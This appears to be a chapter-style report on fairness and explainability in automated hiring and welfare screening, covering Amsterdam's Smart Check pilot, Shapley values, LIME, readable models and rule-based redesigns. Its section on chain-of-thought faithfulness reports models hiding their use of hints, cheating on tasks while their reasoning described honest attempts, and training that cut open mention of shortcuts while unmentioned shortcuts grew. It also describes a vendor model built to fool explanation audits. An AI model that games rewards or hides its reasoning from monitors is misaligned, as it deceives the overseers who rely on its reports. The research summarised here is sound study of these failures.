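Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler design. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the combined result with one $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people from each group, at a lower cost per person.

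Like Dwork and Ilvento's random draw, reserving part of the budget for each group changes the system around the delivery algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. The algorithm then can't spend the whole budget on one group. The comparison suggests that the loss of reach came from Meta's implementation and that fairness doesn't require it.

Giving each group's campaign an equal budget doesn't guarantee equal numbers of impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Advertisers seldom know the race of their audience, and the 2022 settlement barred Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics. Meta would therefore have to split the budget itself, using the estimates of race it already makes. The number of campaigns also grows quickly. Covering the settlement's two sexes and four racial categories would take eight campaigns, and adding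 three age bands would make 24.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Meta could at least adjust its system while ads were running, whereas Amsterdam tried to establish in advance that a model was fair. It took far more care than most organisations do. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real problems among them. An investigator can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home, so a wrong flag does harm even if the city later pays the benefit.

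The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to build a fair welfare model. The team trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model that people can inspect. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, who approved, but the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and several other inputs. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

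Amsterdam ran tests that journalists had designed and gave the journalists the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses those totals. The results by nationality for the first version of the model were as follows:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
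| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of the measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the second, the false positive share, because it wanted groups to bear the burden of wrongful investigations equally. This choice made the bias look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, but by the false positive rate in the third row, they were 1.7 times as likely. The false positive share is calculated out of everyone in the group, so it can stay low when few members are free of problems, even if those few face a high risk of being wrongly flagged.

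The gap was widest between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, and reweighting the training data almost closed it. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating.

Neither claim held up in the live pilot in 2023, when the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first model's biases. Investigations increased, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents fared relatively worse after the reweighting,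 which the city had not checked for. The first model had already wrongly flagged these parents more often than other people.

The model flagged too many real applicants because its cut-off suited the training data, where more than half of the cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22% more often than men, but differences this large often occur in samples of this size when there is no underlying bias.

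The team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but in November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he could not have justified a system with such a bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than men and non-Dutch applicants.

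Being able to inspect the model had not prevented any of this. The city could see how each of the 15 inputs changed a score, but it could not predict who would apply the following summer.

### Testing fairness from end to end

An employer can use these cases to plan a test of its own hiring process.

1. **Choose the final outcome and count people.** For the screening service, the outcome is whether a suitable person reaches an interview. If the employer advertises online, the count should start with who saw the ad, and someone who saw it ten times counts once.
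2. **Measure the current process first.** Amsterdam did this, and so learned that its caseworkers had biases of their own. Without such a baseline, an employer can't tell whether a new system makes matters better or worse.
3. **Set the limits before seeing results.** The employer should write down the fairness criterion, the largest gap it will accept and what it will do if the gap is larger. The groups should include some that the correction wasn't designed for, such as parents, and combinations such as Black women. A minimum number of successful people in each group guards against levelling down.
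4. **Run the process with and without each safeguard.** Imana and colleagues discovered the loss of reach only because they ran the same ads both ways and recorded totals and costs as well as the balance between groups.
5. **Try the system on new applications while the old process still makes the decisions.** The reweighted model in Amsterdam passed on past applications and failed on new ones. The trial also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful flag rates of 10% and 12.2%, a tester needs about 3,200 people in each group, or four times as many as Amsterdam's pilot had in total.
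6. **Count each group at every stage, and repeat the count after any change.** A new prompt, cut-off or advertising budget can alter the result, and so can a different mix of applicants.

Counting applicants at each stage shows where a gap between groups arises. In this invented example, 1,000 suitable people from each group apply. The recruiter reads the advanced applications in order of arrival and runs out of time before finishing them.

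| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Advanced by the model | 800 | 800 |
| Opened by the recruiter | 720 | 600 |
| Invited to an interview | 504 | 420 |

The model advances 80% of each group, and the recruiter invites 70% of the suitable people whose applications they open. Testing either one separately would show nothing wrong. The gap comes from the queue, because more people in group A have friends at the company, hear about the job early and apply first. Dwork and Ilvento recommend putting candidates in random order before anyone assesses them. If the recruiter still opens 1,320 of these applications but in random order, about 660 will come from each group and about 462 people from each will get an interview. The total stays at 924, and neither the model nor the recruiter has to change how they judge a CV.

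## Explaining a model's decisions with algorithms

An engineer has two ways to tell the applicant who scored 66 why the score was not higher. The first is to use a model simple enough for people to read the reason directly from it, which gives an exact account but limits what the service can compute. The second is to keep a complex model and calculate an explanation afterwards. This works with any model, but the explanation may be wrong.

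### Models that people can read

An additive model awards points for each feature, meaning each piece of information about the applicant, and adds them up. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives the general form:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting score, and each f is a curve or table that turns one feature into points. Suppose the screening service used an additive model with a starting score of 30 and these two tables:

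| Years of experience | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 11 | 16 | 19 | 20 |

| Required skills shown, out of four | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 12 | 20 | 25 |

The applicant has four years of experience and three of the four skills, so the score is 30 + 16 + 20 = 66. The missing skill, databases, would raise it to 71. This explanation is completely faithful because it is the calculation that produced the score.

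The drawback is that a skill adds the same number of points whatever else is on the CV. The model can't apply a rule such as "database experience counts only if the applicant can also program", which statisticians call an interaction, unless the engineer adds a separate table for that pair of features.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes two other readable forms, both built to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A scoring system adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts about age and past arrests. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, which means a 50.0% risk, and a 45-year-old with none scores −1, which means 11.9%. A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,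 and anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

People could have written such rules by hand, but an algorithm called CORELS found these in data. It looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, another rule stays in the list only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS solved this case in under a minute.

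### Rudin's argument for using them

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can understand rather than on explanations of black boxes. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or its owner keeps it secret. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would itself be an understandable model and could replace the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong about some decisions. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

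An explanation can predict every decision correctly and still give the wrong reason. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model that uses race can imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history. Someone who mistook the imitation for an explanation would tell a defendant that race caused the score. Rudin thinks ProPublica's journalists made this mistake when they fitted their own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the program depended on race.

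Other explanations are correct but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affect an image classifier's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one highlighting the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute". They look almost the same, so a saliency map doesn't show how the network used the parts it highlights.

Complicated models are also more prone to clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). A rule list that uses three facts would have an error in about 3% of forms. Anyone who reads the list can also see that it uses sex as a factor and can object to that.

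Readability makes faults easier to find but doesn't ensure that anyone finds them in time, as Amsterdam's welfare pilot showed.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin says there is often no significant difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes on tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of past arrests, though many engineers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. CORELS and COMPAS had similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. One team won a prize for submitting an additive model instead, and readable models performed as well as the black boxes on the competition data.

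Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm could have.

Her theoretical explanation is that limited data is often not enough to identify one best model. Many different models then predict about equally well, and a large, varied set of good models is likely to include a simple one. This justifies searching for a readable model but doesn't prove that one exists for every task. It also means that two equally accurate readable models could reject the same applicant for different reasons.

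Later comparisons partly support Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kruschel and others that found strong evidence against a general trade-off, although the study dealt mainly with additive models. However, *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for tables, designed to be interpretable, and reports that it beat the standard readable models on every dataset tested except one, where logistic regression, a simple additive method, did equally well. Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons published to introduce a new method can unintentionally favour it, so this result may overstate how far the older models fall behind.

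Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (a modern additive model) and a method that searches for a formula were best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at yes-or-no classification, and measurable characteristics of the data did not predict which would do best. An employer sorting applicants into "advance" and "reject" would therefore have to try several methods.

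Whether an interpretable model can match a neural network's accuracy depends mostly on the kind of data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where the outcome depends on interactions among many features. Neural networks have a large advantage in image recognition, where the features are raw pixels and listing the points an additive model gives each pixel would explain little. Rudin describes neural networks that instead compare parts of an image with typical examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and are nearly as accurate as the networks they were based on.

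A CV is unstructured text, so a language model could first extract the years of experience and the skills, and an additive model could then score them. People could read how the additive model scores a CV, but the language model would still be a black box that might overlook a skill. An employer that wants the language model to judge the whole text has to calculate explanations afterwards.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

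A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known kind uses Shapley values, which come from a theory of how to divide the proceeds of joint work. For example, a model might estimate the chance that an applicant is suitable from programming experience (feature A) and database experience (feature B).

| Features the model receives | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
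| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

How much A adds depends on when it arrives. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If it comes after B, it raises the output from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

A: ½ × (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.45

B: ½ × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the full output of 0.9 and the starting output of 0.2. This property is called completeness.

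With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so software tests only a sample. Most models also can't run with a feature missing. SHAP, the most popular software for this purpose, typically fills the gap with values from other people in the data and averages the outputs. The attribution is therefore relative to a baseline, here the other applicants, and changing the baseline can change it.

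The figure of 0.45 is easy to mistake for what the applicant would lose without programming experience, which is 0.6, or for what programming would add for someone with neither skill, which is 0.3.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complex one near a single case. The standard method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the complex model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

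Suppose the screening model is a black box that happens to return the same scores as the additive model above. The engineer changes only the applicant's years of experience:

| Years of experience | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 61 | 66 | 69 | 70 |
| Weight | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Because the weights are symmetrical around 4 years, the slope of the best-fitting line is the weighted sum of (years − 4) × score, divided by the weighted sum of (years − 4)²:

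slope = (8 + 10) / (2 + 2) = 4.5

In the surrogate, each year of experience adds 4.5 points. The applicant is 4 points short, so one more year looks sufficient, but the model would give 69, and the service would reject the application again. The surrogate's line overestimates the gain because it averages the steep rise before four years with the flatter part after it. Its slope also depends on how the engineer defines "close", and would be 4.8 with equal weights.

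### Finding the change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Rudin gives the example of a rejected borrower who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. To find such a change, an engineer lists the changes that make sense, tries them on the model, and keeps the smallest one that produces the other decision. For this applicant, one more year of experience gives a score of 69, two more years give 70, and database experience gives 71. Either of the last two would change the decision, so the service could truthfully give either as the explanation.

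The engineer ran the model on the altered CV, so the counterfactual is correct for that model and that edit. Neither Shapley values nor a surrogate model offers this assurance. But someone has to decide which change counts as the smallest. One applicant might learn databases in a few weeks, while another may already have a second year of experience and have forgotten to list it. Rudin raises this objection to counterfactuals in general, arguing that the smallest change differs from person to person and may depend on facts that are not in the data.

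### Methods that disagree

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, note that different methods routinely disagree about which features drive the same prediction. This can happen even when each calculation is correct. For example, suppose an applicant has 12 years of experience and gets the maximum of 20 points for it. SHAP compares this applicant with other applicants, who get 12 points for experience on average, so the Shapley value for experience is +8. LIME compares the applicant's CV with near copies showing 10 to 14 years, which all score the same, so it gives experience no credit.

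An applicant who hears only one of these answers could draw the wrong conclusion. The employer has to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a method, and should not pick the method whose answer it prefers.

### Explanations made to look innocent

A dishonest or careless operator can misuse this freedom. If a different name on the CV would also have raised the score to 70, a rejection letter that mentions only database experience is true but conceals discrimination.

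Another weakness of SHAP and LIME is that they query the model with artificial cases. When SHAP replaces some of an applicant's values with other people's, it can produce a 22-year-old with 15 years of experience. A vendor could build a model that recognises such impossible combinations and scores them only on skills, while penalising real applicants for their age. The explanation would then mostly describe the model's behaviour on artificial cases. An auditor can guard against this by testing matched pairs of realistic CVs.

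An attribution can also fail to reveal bias when nobody has manipulated it. Suppose the score depends only on the length of an applicant's career break, a proxy for sex, and falls by 3 points for every month. An applicant with exactly the average score receives a Shapley value of zero for the break, because there is no difference from the average to explain. Another month would still lower that applicant's score by 3 points.

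### The impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem applies to any method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline to the case.

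A user can't tell from a feature's attribution alone whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the case, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. For example, suppose two hiring models use only years of experience. Both give an applicant with eight years a score of 66, and the average score is 55 in both, so both produce an attribution of +11. In the first model, a ninth year raises the score to 70. In the second, which treats the applicant as overqualified, it lowers the score to 62.

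The theorem states the result in terms of two rates. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it isn't. For any rule that uses only the attribution, in the worst case over all the models considered:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The proof requires that the model could be flexible, as moderately sized neural networks are, and that the baseline includes cases some distance from the one being explained. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer.

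A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used explanation methods to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and methods that measure the model's sensitivity at the exact input being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

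*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to individual features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that give credit to groups of features. For CVs, such a method could give one share of the credit to "database work" instead of separate shares to a job title, a course and a certificate that usually appear together.

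### What defenders can reply

The theorem rules out certain conclusions from an attribution, but attributions may still contain information. Selbæk and Hammer tested how much by trying to rebuild a model from its attributions. They averaged the attributions for each value of a feature, added up the averages for each new case, and compared the totals with the model's predictions. They measured the match with R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

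Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP reached 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Shuffling the effects so that they no longer matched the right values lowered SHAP's figure to −0.42. The explanations captured a good deal of how these models used their inputs. But the test combines explanations of many cases into an overall pattern, so it supports using SHAP to learn what a model generally relies on but doesn't show that the reasons given to one applicant are right.

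The same study found that some popular measures of explanation quality are unreliable. Two of them, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on few features, scored a deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one. A high score on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's explanations are good.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose asking a precise question and running the model until the answer is clear. Checking whether any of ten features matters, without prior knowledge of where the model might react, could take roughly 20,000 runs. A narrower question takes far fewer. To find out whether database experience would have raised this applicant's score to 70, the service needs one edited CV and enough repeated runs to average out the language model's random variation.

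### Whether a language model's written reasons are faithful

A language model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the score, even though it looks like the plain-language explanation people want and takes no extra work to get.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises several ways to check whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. Testers can ask for the answer without reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same each time, it probably did not depend on the reasoning. Testers can also rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning, which should not change the answer.

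*Position* (2026) describes a check that suits the screening service better because it tests the stated reason itself. If the model wrote that missing database experience was decisive, the tester adds that experience and scores the CV again. If the score stays at 66, the stated reason was not decisive. In the reverse test, the tester changes something the reasons don't mention, such as the applicant's name, and checks whether the score changes.

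A common version of the reverse test hides a hint to the answer in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing, revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 open models by Young that found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

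*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds that these percentages change with the classifier that decides whether a piece of reasoning counts as faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other language models, but the earlier study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. An employer therefore can't apply a published figure to CVs and would have to run the checks on its own model and prompt.

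### When training changes the reasoning but not the behaviour

If a model's written reasoning reveals bad behaviour, an obvious fix is to penalise such reasoning during training. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The analysis looked at shortcuts, where the model gets a good grade without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test.

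Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew. In a comparable run where the grading no longer included the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. It was a small run, and Google did not use the result in any product.

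A model's stated reasoning can also become less faithful when nobody is trying to suppress bad reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a common penalty, which keeps their outputs close to those they produced before training, learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve them. One plausible cause is that honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

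For the screening service, this means an employer should not train a model to stop mentioning race or sex in its reasons and then treat their absence as evidence of fairness. *Position* proposes training models so that their stated reasons match their behaviour when the tester changes the input. This rewards accurate reasons rather than acceptable wording, so it may avoid the problem, but a model could still learn to pass only the kinds of checks used in training.

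### What researchers can explain about one decision

An engineer can change a fact in the CV and run the model again to establish whether that fact affected the score and by how much. A researcher can test the effect of a concept in a similar way by changing the model's internal activations. The editing method that Karvonen and Marks used to reduce bias could work for this. If the score rises from 66 to 69 when the researcher neutralises the direction associated with race, something along that direction was lowering the applicant's score by three points. This figure is an estimate, because the edit may also disturb other parts of the model's assessment.

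Researchers can also sometimes tell which parts of the written reasoning mattered. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites one study in which damaging a step stopped affecting the answer once the reasoning was 70–85% complete, and another that found models decide on answers before they write any reasoning. When this happens, the written reasoning is a justification for an answer already chosen, even if it sounds sensible.

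All these methods test only causes that someone has already thought of. None of them can list everything that led to the 66, or show that no improper cause has been left out. For example, if nobody thinks to vary the applicant's postcode, its effect stays hidden.

The written record may also become less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. As a model works out more internally, readers can learn less from its written reasoning, even if every sentence in it is true.

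## Designing a system whose decisions can be explained

Methods that explain a model start from a finished score and work backwards. A designer can instead build the system to produce the explanation as it reaches a decision. How much this helps depends on who needs the explanation and what they must do with it.

| Who | Task | Information needed | Does it require a view inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
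| Applicant | Correct wrong data | The facts the service took from the CV | No |
| Applicant | Contest the decision | The requirement they missed and what would have met it | Only if the model judged the requirement |
| Engineer | Find the source of an error | The output of each step | Not to find the faulty step, but perhaps to repair it |
| Auditor | Check that the service followed its own rules | Inputs, versions, cut-offs and overrides | No |

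Suppose the applicant who scored 66 does have database experience, but the text extraction software dropped the page of the CV that mentions it. A feature attribution could correctly show that missing database experience lowered the score, but the applicant would still not know what went wrong. With a copy of the extracted text, the applicant could quickly see that the page was missing.

### Passing a readable result between stages

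Designers can split a task into stages so that a person can inspect what passes between them. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for eye scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The first neural network labels each point in a three-dimensional scan of the retina as one of 15 classes, such as a type of tissue or a sign of disease. The second network receives only this labelled map and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

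The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients. The two best of eight human experts, using only the scans, were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time. A single network trained to go straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so the readable step did not reduce accuracy.

When De Fauw and colleagues tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The maps revealed that the fault lay in the first network, which had marked extra layers of retina in the unfamiliar images. They retrained only that network, adding 152 labelled scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients). The second network needed no new examples of correct referrals.

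A doctor can check whether the first network marked fluid where there is fluid. But if the doctor accepts the map and disagrees with the referral, nothing in the system shows why the second network produced it. De Fauw and colleagues also caution that in other areas of medicine, a map with one label per point may leave out information needed for the diagnosis. Still, the map has an advantage over reasons that a language model writes beside a score, because the second network has no other information about the patient and must base the referral on the map.

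*AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) divides CV screening in a similar way. One language model extracts skills, experience and education from the CV. Another awards points in five categories, including up to 4 for work experience and up to 2 for skills. A rejected applicant could learn that their experience earned 2 of 4 points but not why, because a model still assigns the points. The first model may also infer missing details, so the score could depend on something the applicant never wrote.

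### Letting written rules decide

If the model only extracts facts and ordinary software applies written rules to them, the opaque second stage disappears. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) recommends this for public services, using language models as an interface to explicit legal rules and never to make decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives some support for this division. On the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, GPT-4.1 extracted formal facts such as dates and parties with over 97% accuracy, while the models' legal reasoning scored below 40%. Newer models reason far better, and a date is easier to extract than a skill, so the gap between extraction and reasoning may be much smaller for CVs today.

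Models can also misapply written rules. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided 61 of 68 cases under an invented spacecraft certification law. The other seven were run ten times each, and the model got all 70 runs wrong. A prompt that drew attention to the exemptions cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals. By April most of the failures had disappeared, although the supplier had announced no new version.

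In their alternative, language models draft the rules and a logic engine applies them. The engine gave the expected answer in all 225 of their test cases, but this only shows that it follows the rules, which could themselves be wrong. In a better test, on 949 cases from LegalBench, a published set of legal tasks, the engine was more accurate than each of three leading models. The researchers' company, Aethis, is deploying the engine, so they have an interest in the result. One model matched the engine on 20 especially hard insurance cases. Even if models applied rules perfectly, written rules would still have the advantage that people can read them and rerun them years later with the same result.

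The remaining risk lies in the rules and the extracted facts. "Years of paid experience" is a fact that two people reading the same CV would usually record the same way. "Communication skills, 0 to 5" is a judgement, and asking the model for it means treating an opinion as a fact. Rules also can't give credit for a talent that nobody thought to include. De Fauw and colleagues lost no accuracy by splitting their task, but an employer might. The employer could check by trying both designs on the pairs of stronger and weaker CVs that Castleman and colleagues built.

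### The redesigned screening service

The screening service could combine these ideas as follows:

1. The language model fills in a form with the applicant's years of experience and the four required skills. For each entry, it copies the supporting line from the CV or writes "not found".
2. Ordinary software checks that each copied line appears in the CV. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) added a similar step when extracting facts from criminal court opinions, because its model occasionally invented wording.
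3. Fixed rules turn the form into points and compare the total with the cut-off.
4. Software writes the letter from the rules' calculation.

The rules can use the points from the additive model described earlier. This applicant would still score 66 and would receive this letter:

> Your application for the backend software engineering job scored 66. We pass applications to a recruiter if they score at least 70, so we are not taking yours further. An AI model took facts from your CV, and fixed rules turned them into points. No person has reviewed the decision. Every applicant starts with 30 points. Your four years of experience ("Backend developer, 2022–2026") earned 16 points, and three of the four required skills earned 20. Those three were programming ("built payment services in Python"), testing ("wrote automated tests for each release") and cloud hosting ("moved our servers to the cloud").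 We found no database experience. You would have scored 71 with database experience, or 70 with six years of experience instead of four. If your CV shows database experience that we missed, you can tell us where and we will recalculate your score. You can also ask a recruiter to review the decision.

The applicant can use this letter without knowing anything about the language model. If their CV includes the line "maintained the PostgreSQL servers" (PostgreSQL is a database program), they can point to it, and staff can correct the form without finding out why the model missed it. To check whether the model misses skills more often in one group's CVs, the employer would have to compare many applicants' forms with their CVs.

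### True reasons that don't help

A rejection letter can contain only true statements and still not tell the applicant everything they need to change. Suppose the job also required a start within three months, and this applicant had offered to start in six. If the letter mentioned only the lack of database experience, the applicant could gain that experience, apply again and receive another rejection.

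Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in rule systems for software access and US public benefits. In that study, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees rejection whatever the other facts are. An explanation can help only if it cites at least one fact from every reason. In one example, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for rejection, so each was a separate reason. The model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced them and reapplied, the housing authority would reject it again because of the home.

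The study collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. When a rejection had several reasons, acting on 37% of the explanations that fully stated a correct reason would still have left the person rejected. The leading commercial models gave usable explanations in 92–99% of these cases. But with four or more independent reasons, six of the nine sets of results from commercial and extended-reasoning models fell below 80%.

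Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules. In the redesigned service, software can try every relevant change to the form and list the combinations that would reverse the decision. Sometimes there are none that an applicant could act on. If every possible combination of facts is equally common, 45–86% of the rejections with several reasons in the three benefit systems would have stood because of facts that people can't reasonably change. For applicants in that position, an explanation is useful mainly for checking and contesting the decision.

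### Requiring sources

The quoted lines on the form are citations, and the software check catches any that the model invented. But a real line may still fail to support the claim. For example, "Attended a talk on databases" doesn't show database experience.

Unsupported claims are common when models cite web pages. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and then checked the cited pages. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. When the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model did the checking and counted uncertain cases as unsupported, which may understate the share of supported claims.

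Other studies give different rates. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measured citation accuracy of 40–68% for three public AI search engines and 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which research systems scored between 78% and 94%. None of these figures applies directly to quotations from a single CV, so the employer should have people check a sample of its own forms.

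A citation can also support a claim without having influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes such a citation as correct but not faithful. In its example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany using what it learned in training, then cites a document that contains the same fact.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily such citations arise. They asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model first named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the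 plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

Citations moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three versions of the model with rewards for correct answers, and these did no better overall. The copied words are an artificial trap, so the figures show how easily citations move, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

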